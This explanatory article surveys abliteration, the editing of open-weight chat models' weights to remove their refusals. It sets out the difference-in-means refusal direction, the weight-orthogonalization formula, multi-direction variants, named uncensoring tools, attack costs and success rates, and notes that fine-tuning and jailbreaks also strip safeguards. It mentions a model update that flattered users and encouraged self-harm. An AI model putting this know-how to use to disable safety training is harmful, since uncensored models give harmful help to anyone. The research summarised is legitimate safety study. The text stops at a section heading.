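# Abliterated language models: how refusals are removed, what full output probabilities reveal about memorised text, and what risks follow

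## What is an open-weight model, why does it refuse, and what does it output?

Abliteration is a way of editing a chat model's weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to turn an input into an output. Abliteration changes some of them directly, without further training. This is possible because many developers release open-weight models, which are language models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

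Anyone who runs a model from its downloaded weights can also read the probability it gives to every possible next word. Researchers use those probabilities to find out which passages of its training text the model has memorised.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers to call these models "open-weight" rather than "open source", the term news coverage often uses, because most developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. The hardware needed to run these models varies widely. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, could run on a personal computer and the larger, gpt-oss-120b, on a single graphics processor, according to BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI releases first open-weight AI language models* (2025). Meta's Muse Spark is far bigger, with 816 billion weights, of which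 42 billion are active at a time. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*.

### From text to scores

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. One older GPT-3 tokenizer, for example, splits the word "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it can use, and in current models it often has more than 100,000 entries.

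Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that consists of a stack of layers. For each token of the input, the model first looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its result. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block does further work on the current position alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

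$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state of the stream after that layer. No layer overwrites the stream. If a later layer is to cancel what an earlier one wrote, it has to add the opposite. Since all the components read from and write to one shared stream, it makes sense to look for a single direction in it that matters across many layers, a point that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) spells out. The refusal direction, which the original form of abliteration removes, is a direction of this kind.

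After the last layer, one more matrix (the "unembedding") converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The complete list of logits is the output vector.

Some interpretability papers use "output vector" to mean what a single neuron adds to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the result of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons, each of which contributes a fixed vector scaled by how active the neuron is. That vector is internal to the model and has the same width as the residual stream. The output vector that matters for memorised text is instead the list of scores for the next token.

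Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every result is above zero and together they add up to 1. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and has just read a request that it might or might not refuse:

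| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Sorry | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| The | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The model's computation ends with these numbers. A separate, much simpler procedure, called decoding, uses them to pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Sure". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one reply in four would open with "Sorry".

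Two settings commonly adjust the draw. Temperature divides every score before the softmax, and a value below 1 shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, as the last column shows. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their total probability to reach a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "Sure" and "Sorry" are enough because they total 0.910, so "The" is dropped and the remaining two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

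The token that decoding picks is added to the end of the input, and the model computes a new output vector for the next position. This repeats until the reply is complete. A refusal rate therefore describes a set of weights together with a decoding method. Under greedy decoding, for example, the toy model never opens with an apology, even though it gives that opening a probability of one quarter. The model's token probabilities also give a probability to any text, including text the model did not write. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

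### How a model learns to refuse

Nothing in the architecture makes a model refuse. Refusals come from training, and developers train in two stages.

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures for this stage. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and the intermediate versions along with the weights. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more from a mix aimed at mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on long documents. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about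 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and the second stage took about nine days.

That second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant. The two are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues put some instruction data into the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training.

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, outlines the usual training sequence. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example requests with good replies. For harmful requests, the good reply is a refusal. They then train the model on comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to score replies based on people's choices between them, and developers train the chat model to produce replies that score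 well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no scoring model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of replies, one of them marked as better.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one way to create such pairs during safety training. The model being trained wrote three answers to each harmful prompt, sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9. If at least one answer was a refusal and another was unsafe, the two became a pair, with the refusal as the preferred reply. The model therefore learned from refusals that it already produced some of the time. The recipe also filtered the general instruction data to remove every reply that opened with a refusal, so that refusals came from the safety data.

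Refusal examples can be a small part of the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO. CoCoNot, one of the safety sets in that mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs.

Instruction-tuned models also use a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. After certain requests in this format, a refusal is a likely continuation of the text, just as a closing bracket is likely after an opening one.

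*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of post-training by testing successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Another language model judged whether each answer gave real help.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
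|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final instruction-tuned model | 3.9% | 9.8% |

All of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and some of it was lost by the end of training. The judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive assistance, and 39% of the base model's answers did. The other 61% could include rambling, unhelpful text as well as refusals.

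Post-training does not automatically reduce unsafe answers, either. When Olmo's developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the version they trained on a general mix of tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, more than the base model did. The versions differ in both data and training objective, so the comparison cannot identify the cause, but it is consistent with the simple explanation that a model refuses when its training contains refusals.

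The training method also affects how refusal works inside the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to three models by supervised fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and by preference optimisation. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models. No method spread refusal over many components while also preserving general ability and leaving refusal open to small corrections.

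Developers often publish the base model next to the instruction-tuned one. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes, could therefore compare such pairs for Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B. But Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen3 32B has no public base model.

### Hosted and local models

Most people use a language model through an app or a programming interface (API), while the model runs on a provider's computers. The provider can screen requests and replies with separate filters, watch for misuse, enforce rules on use and quickly replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.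 OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose files people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It could stop distributing the files, but copies people have already downloaded would still work.

Someone who runs an open-weight model locally has all the control that a provider has over a hosted model. Any filters that come with the model are separate programs, which Casper and colleagues call trivial to disable. The user can record the residual stream at any layer and token, choose the decoding method, overwrite any weight and read the full output vector. Hosted services return only a small part of the output probabilities, or none.

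A model is open-weight if its developer has published the weights, and local if it runs on the user's own hardware. Amazon offers OpenAI's open-weight models on its Bedrock cloud service, and some API providers offer Muse Spark. Customers of these services send and receive text, and have no more access to the model's internals than users of a closed model.

Users can also alter some closed models, because some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. Removing them is far cheaper when the weights are public, and nobody can reverse it.

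### Removing refusals and reading probabilities

A user who has a model's weights can remove its refusals and read its full probabilities, and can do either without the other. Refusal training changes which tokens receive high scores, but it does not hide the scores. Even when an unedited model is about to refuse a request, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, including the first word of the answer it will not give, and a local user can read all of them. In the toy example, "Sure" has a probability even if the reply opens with "Sorry".

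To measure how much abliteration changes a model, Young ran 100 harmless prompts through the original and abliterated versions and compared the probabilities each gave for the first token of the reply. Young compared them using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The calculation requires the distributions from both versions.

An uncensored model is one whose refusals somebody has removed. The two main methods are abliteration and further training. In further training, the user collects examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests and trains the model on them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under 200 dollars of computing, and that Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even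 harmless training data can weaken refusals, so a user may partly uncensor a model without meaning to.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the work on which abliteration rests, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) stress that their edit requires neither gradient-based training nor examples of harmful answers. It does require harmful requests, because the editor has to observe how the model's activations differ when it reads them. Besides making a model comply, further training can teach it new material, including harmful skills it lacked, whereas an edit that only deletes a direction gives it no new text to learn from.

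A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. Unlike either of these routes, it leaves the weights unchanged, works on hosted models too, and lasts only as long as the conversation. Some models answer freely because nobody trained them to refuse. These include base models and some chat models, such as Zephyr-7B-beta, one of the sixteen models in Young's comparison. Its developers tuned it with DPO without explicit attention to safety, and warned that it was likely to produce problematic text when prompted to do so.

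## How does abliteration remove a model's refusals?

Arditi and colleagues published the original form of abliteration in 2024. It has two steps. The first is to find a direction in the residual stream along which a model's activations differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. The second, which they called "weight orthogonalization", is to change the weights so that no part of the model can add anything to the stream along that direction. The word "abliteration" looks like a blend of "ablation" and "obliterate". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Hugging Face blog post by Maxime Labonne, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, for the word, but he may not have been the first to use it.

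### Finding the direction

The editor needs two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The model reads them all, and the editor records the residual stream after each request ends and before the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues used 320 requests, half of each kind, and held a fifth of them back for checking. Individual requests differ in topic, length and wording. Averaging over many of them cancels out most of that variation, and the difference between the two averages keeps whatever separates the groups consistently:

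$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $\mu$ is a mean activation. Dividing $d$ by its length gives $r$, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

This subtraction could produce an $r$ that tracks subject matter instead of refusal, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in subject. Each layer and token position also gives a different candidate $d$. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested every candidate on the requests they had held back. Removing a good candidate should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Removal should also leave the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged, which they checked with KL divergence.

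To run so many tests quickly, they estimated refusals from the output vector instead of generating replies. Each model opens its refusals with a few typical tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The probabilities of those tokens add up to $P_{\text{refusal}}$, which they converted to log-odds:

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

In the three-token toy model above, "Sorry" is the only token that opens a refusal. Its probability is 0.245, so the log-odds are about −1.13. A negative value means the reply is more likely to open another way. Arditi and colleagues also ruled out candidates too close to the output, because removing one might only stop the model from producing the word "I".

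### Removing it from the activations or from the weights

The dot product of $r$ and a residual-stream vector $x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$. To remove the direction, subtract that much of $r$:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the effect. Let $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let $x = (2, 1)$. Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting $2r = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $x$ leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of $x'$ and $r$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so $x'$ has no component along $r$.

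A user can run this subtraction while the model works, at every layer and every token. To make the change permanent, the editor applies it to the matrices whose output goes straight into the residual stream. These are the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector, and the final matrix of every attention and feed-forward block. (Some models have a further embedding matrix for a token's position.) The editor replaces each such matrix $W$ with

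$$W' = W - r\,(r^{\top} W)$$

This formula removes the component along $r$ from every column of $W$. Some blocks also add a constant vector, and its component along $r$ is removed too.

The two operations are equivalent because each block adds a weighted sum of its final matrix's columns to the stream, and subtracting the component along $r$ before or after summing gives the same result. Suppose a block's final matrix has the columns (2, 1) and (0, 1), each with weight 1. The block adds (2, 2) to the stream, and removing the component along $r$ leaves (0.32, −0.24). Editing the columns first turns them into (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.48, 0.36), which also sum to (0.32, −0.24).

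The residual stream is the sum of a starting vector and everything the blocks add, so if none of these terms has a component along $r$, the stream never has one either. The first block of the edited model therefore receives the same vector as the first block of an unedited model under continuous removal, and it computes the same result. The same is true of every later block. The two methods are equivalent only if the subtraction covers every layer and token and the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream.

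Removing refusals while the model runs requires special software around it, whereas editing the weights produces an ordinary model file that other people can download and run like the original. Arditi and colleagues estimate that producing such a file for a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing.

### What happens when the direction is removed or added

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and identified a separate refusal direction for each. Some of the models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning and others through preference optimisation.

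In the first test, the models received 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including malware and harassment. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, refusals fell sharply in every model, and a separate safety classifier labelled many more of the replies unsafe. The classifier was needed because the refusal count relied on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish would have counted as compliance.

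In the second test, the researchers added $d$, at its full length, to the activations of models reading 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The two tests together make a stronger case than either alone, because damage to the model could explain why removing a direction stops refusals, but not why adding the same direction produces fluent refusals of harmless requests.

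They also tested the models with permanently edited weights on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and used a classifier to count the replies in which the model did not refuse. The benchmark's rules call for each model's default system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Anyone who runs a model locally can delete that prompt, so the researchers also reported results without it.

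| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

In the last column, which is the relevant one for someone who controls the weights, the edit worked on most requests in all six models. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the edited 70-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in twenty. Something other than the deleted direction could evidently still keep it from complying. The prompt's wording does not seem to be the whole explanation, since further tests pointed to a difference in how the two model families respond to system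 prompts in general.

Further evidence comes from a jailbreak in which certain strings of apparent nonsense, appended to a harmful request, make a model answer it. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that activations on harmful requests normally extend far along the refusal direction, and still do when a random string is appended. With a string that works as a jailbreak, they look much like activations on harmless requests. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction also shift their attention from the request to the string. The jailbreak therefore suppressed the refusal direction, although nobody had designed it to do so. The researchers tested only one string on one small model, and they call the analysis preliminary.

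"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its main result as evidence that such a direction exists, found by a method that is probably not the best one. It leaves open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Is there only one refusal direction?

The 2024 paper whose title attributes refusal to "a single direction" showed that removing one suitable direction is usually enough to stop a model refusing harmful requests. It did not establish whether removing a different direction would also work, or whether the model's other refusals, such as declining a question it cannot answer, depend on the same direction. Later studies have tested both.

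Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Instead of subtracting averages, they started from random vectors and improved them step by step until removing a vector stopped refusals and adding it caused them. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has both effects. Each region has the shape of a cone:

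$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

The vectors $b_1$ to $b_n$ are perpendicular to one another, and the cone contains every combination of them with non-negative coefficients, except the one where all coefficients are zero. With two vectors, $0.6b_1 + 0.8b_2$ lies in the cone, but $0.6b_1 - 0.8b_2$ does not. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, so infinitely many directions can control refusal. As the number of dimensions increased, more of the directions drawn from the cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models, where the decline was faster.

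Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other equally strong at every layer. Several directions passed this test, and removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random vector, although each additional direction they found was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions at once worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original difference-in-means direction.

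A threshold would explain why a model with several independent refusal directions stops refusing when it loses one. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signals total at least 10, and a harmful request produces signals of 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 12. Removing any one of them brings the total below 10, and adding 10 along any one direction makes the model refuse a harmless request. This is only an interpretation, but it shows how Arditi's results can be consistent with the cones.

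Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that averaging the activations from harmful requests discards information, because those activations vary. Their method fits a grid of points to the activations, with each point representing a cluster of similar ones, and subtracts the harmless mean from each point to get a set of closely related directions. They prove that a grid with a single point settles close to the ordinary mean, so the original method is a special case of theirs. They tested seven ordinary chat models and one that its developers had hardened against jailbreaks, and report that removing several of these directions suppressed refusals better than removing one. Part of that advantage may come from the automated search they used, which chose the combination of directions that produced the most harmful answers on a validation set.

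In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can both cause and suppress it, and adding more brings little or no improvement. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a reply as a success only if it was also coherent. Several ways of calculating the single direction worked about equally well, which fits the finding that many different directions can work.

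Piras and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 3B, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement. The choice of directions might explain it, and seems to matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues added directions in a fixed order without checking which combinations worked best, and with three or more, the Qwen model's replies began to lose coherence. Wollschläger and colleagues similarly found that combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no improvement, while combining independent directions did.

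### Do all refusals use the same direction?

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as when a request is too vague to answer, is beyond the model's abilities, or assumes that the model has a body. Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusing vague or impossible requests.

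When the researchers added these directions, though, the refusal rates were similar. Adding any of the 11 to Gemma 2 made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of harmless ones, but its explanations varied. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports the same pattern for refusals caused by a lack of knowledge and refusals made for safety. The two have separate directions, adding either generally increases refusals, and the reason the model gives depends on which one the researchers add.

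Removal is less uniform. Joad and colleagues removed one direction from each model and counted how many harmful requests it answered that it had previously refused. They also tried a mixed direction, calculated from requests drawn from all 11 categories in turn.

| Model | Removing the main safety direction | Range across all 11 directions | Removing the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12.5% | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
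| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8% | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

These figures conflict with earlier results. Arditi and colleagues also tested Qwen 7B, and removing one direction from it got past refusal on 79.2% of their benchmark requests. Joad and colleagues also report elsewhere in their paper that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the first column. The two teams used different requests, and Joad and colleagues averaged over 32 of each kind where Arditi and colleagues used 128, so the quality of the estimate may partly explain the conflict. But removing the mixed direction, which is also a single direction, worked on most requests in all three models. The table is therefore evidence that the choice of requests matters a great deal, but only weak evidence that removing one direction cannot be enough.

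Joad and colleagues explain the common effect using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. All 11 categories shared a small core of features, and each also had its own features that shaped the style of the refusal. Adding any of the directions activates this shared core.

Removing the safety direction does not seem to stop every refusal. After Joad and colleagues removed it, refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% remained for vague, impossible and similar requests. Wang and colleagues instructed their two models to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the safety direction had little effect on these refusals. They also tried removing directions made specifically for these refusals, by contrasting refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions, but this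 had little effect either. Llama 3.1 still refused after as many as five were removed, and in Qwen2.5 the removal changed the refusals but also damaged the text. An abliterated model may therefore still refuse when its instructions tell it to, which could partly explain what happened with Llama 2's system prompt. This cannot be the full explanation, because in Wang's experiments removing one direction was enough even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests.

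Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, which complicates the removal of refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) starts from 100 harmful requests that the models always refused. Steering the residual stream away from refusal worked less well when the model kept its original chain of thought than when it wrote a new one. Copying a compliant chain of thought from a steered run into an unsteered one also affected the outcome. Refusal in these models therefore depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. A permanent weight edit is active while the model writes its reasoning, so it most resembles steering with a new chain of thought, which worked better.

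### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their direction represented refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template that follows it. They looked especially at harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

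At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped with harmless ones that it answered. Leaving out the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3, and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2.

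Zhao and colleagues calculated one direction from each position. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either could make a model refuse, but their effects differed in a second experiment. The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

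Abliteration, as Arditi and colleagues designed it, records activations at the template tokens that follow the request. Zhao's evidence suggests that these activations mostly reflect the decision to refuse, so the model's internal classification of a request as harmful should largely survive the edit.

### How later methods differ

The original edit is a fixed calculation in which the editor subtracts one average from another, picks the best candidate direction and applies one formula to the weights. Later methods differ from it in how they choose directions, how many they remove, or how they change the weights.

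Removing refusals may also affect a model's other behaviour. The original method checks for such side effects only when it compares finished candidates, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues try to limit them during the search itself. Their procedure adjusts a vector to meet three goals at once: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse, and removing it should leave the model's token probabilities on harmless requests unchanged. KL divergence measures the third, and the researcher decides how much it counts. The search changes only the vector, not the model's weights. It is less simple than the original method because it also needs gradients and sample answers to harmful requests. The researchers took those answers from the model itself, with the ordinary difference-in-means direction removed.

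When a method removes several directions one after another, a later subtraction can put back part of what an earlier one took out, unless the directions are perpendicular. For example, removing $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $r$. Removing the direction (1, 0) from that leaves (0, −0.6), which has a component of −0.48 along $r$. Piras and colleagues subtract their directions in sequence. Wang and colleagues remove the whole space the directions span in one operation, which leaves no component along any of them.

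A third approach, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, does not require the edit to delete a chosen direction. The original edit makes a rank-one change to each matrix, which means that every column changes along the same line. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation also allows higher-rank changes and finds them by optimisation. This makes it more like fine-tuning, which also adjusts numbers until the output meets a target. Its developer proposed it believing that removing a direction increasingly fails on newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases and found that it held for some pairs but not others.

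### Why the knowledge stays

Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse and leaves most of its other computation intact. The residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B has 5,120 dimensions, and the original edit removes one. The layers can still retrieve and combine information in the remaining dimensions, and the procedure doesn't target particular facts for deletion.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. Later refusal training rewards the model for declining requests but not for forgetting, so a model that declines every question about a subject could still contain everything it learned about it. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused a substantial number of requests, and refusal directions taken from instruction-tuned models also worked on those base models. Post-training may therefore mainly strengthen a behaviour that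 pre-training already produced.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen before, yet the internal signal that marks those requests as harmful hardly changed. This is direct evidence that the models still recognised the requests as harmful. The experiment used fine-tuning, so it applies to abliteration only by analogy, but the question-and-answer test on the refusal direction supports the same conclusion.

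Abliteration can preserve a model's knowledge and still change behaviour other than refusal. Most general benchmark scores barely changed in Arditi's edited models, but *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found shifts in decisions on a task that never triggered refusals.

If pre-training left out the details of a dangerous procedure, an abliterated model will still attempt an answer, which may be vague or wrong. The success rates in this research measure how often a classifier judged that a reply complied with a harmful request, not whether the instructions would work.

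## What else does abliteration change in a model?

Removing the refusal direction can change any behaviour that partly depends on it. The size of the change depends on the model and the tool used. Most abliterated models keep nearly all of their general ability, but some become considerably worse at mathematics. All 13 models in the original study also scored slightly lower on a truthfulness test.

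### General ability and mathematics

Arditi and colleagues ran several standard benchmarks on their models before and after the edit. The average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, fell by about half a percentage point. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the scores of 12 of the 13 models changed by at most 1.6 points, while Qwen 7B's fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

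Those results come from one careful method. Young compared four freely available tools on sixteen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. DECCP and ErisForge calculate a direction and remove it in a single pass. Heretic makes 50 trial edits to each model, varying the layers and the strength of the edit, and searches for a version that refuses little and otherwise behaves like the original. The fourth tool, FailSpy, worked on only five of the models. Young had benchmark scores from before and after the edit for three models, and the GSM8K results differed sharply:

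| Model | Unedited score | Change with Heretic | Change with DECCP | Change with ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58% | −4.47 points | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

The best and worst results both come from Yi. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain the gain of 1.51 points but not the loss of 18.81. Most of Heretic's average loss of 7.81 points comes from Yi. On MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, no tool lowered any of the three models' scores by more than 1.6 points.

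Mathematics may suffer more because a wrong step spoils the steps after it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step solution about 90% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 74%. Young also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some internal representations. This does not fit well with the results from the other two tools, which left Yi's mathematics intact, unless they also removed less of its refusal. They may have, because Young's main refusal counts cover only Heretic, whose edited Yi still refused 25 of 100 harmful requests. Young also ran each edit only once. The GSM8K answers were marked by strict matching, so a model would also have lost points for formatting its final answer differently.

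There is some evidence that more forceful interventions do more damage. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in a text. Plain removal of the refusal direction barely changed perplexity on general text in six Llama and Qwen models. The largest rise was from 7.55 to 7.94, in Qwen2.5 7B.

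Their own method shifts and reshapes the activations from harmful requests until their average and spread match those from harmless requests. Compared with deleting a direction alone, applying this method at two layers of Llama 2 7B raised the share of harmful replies from 70.7% to 80.4%, but it also raised perplexity from 9.16 to 15.93. In Qwen2.5 14B, it produced a similar share of harmful replies with much less damage. In Llama 2 13B, matching the activations along ten dimensions instead of two pushed perplexity to 45.1 and produced fewer harmful replies, so a stronger intervention does not always remove more refusals.

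Abliteration usually costs less general ability than fine-tuning a model on harmful answers. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed refusals from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. They abliterated one copy of each model and fine-tuned another on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They trained a third by reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded the copy's own harmful replies. All three methods brought harmful compliance close to the maximum score. The table gives the average of the five tests of core ability that they report:

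| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59.9% | 68.8% |
| Abliterated | 59.3% | 69.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 56.5% | 50.6% |

The abliterated versions scored within a point of the originals, while fine-tuning lowered Llama's score by 18 points. Most of this fine-tuning used just 64 harmful requests, and a different set of examples might have done less damage.

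### How developers check an edit
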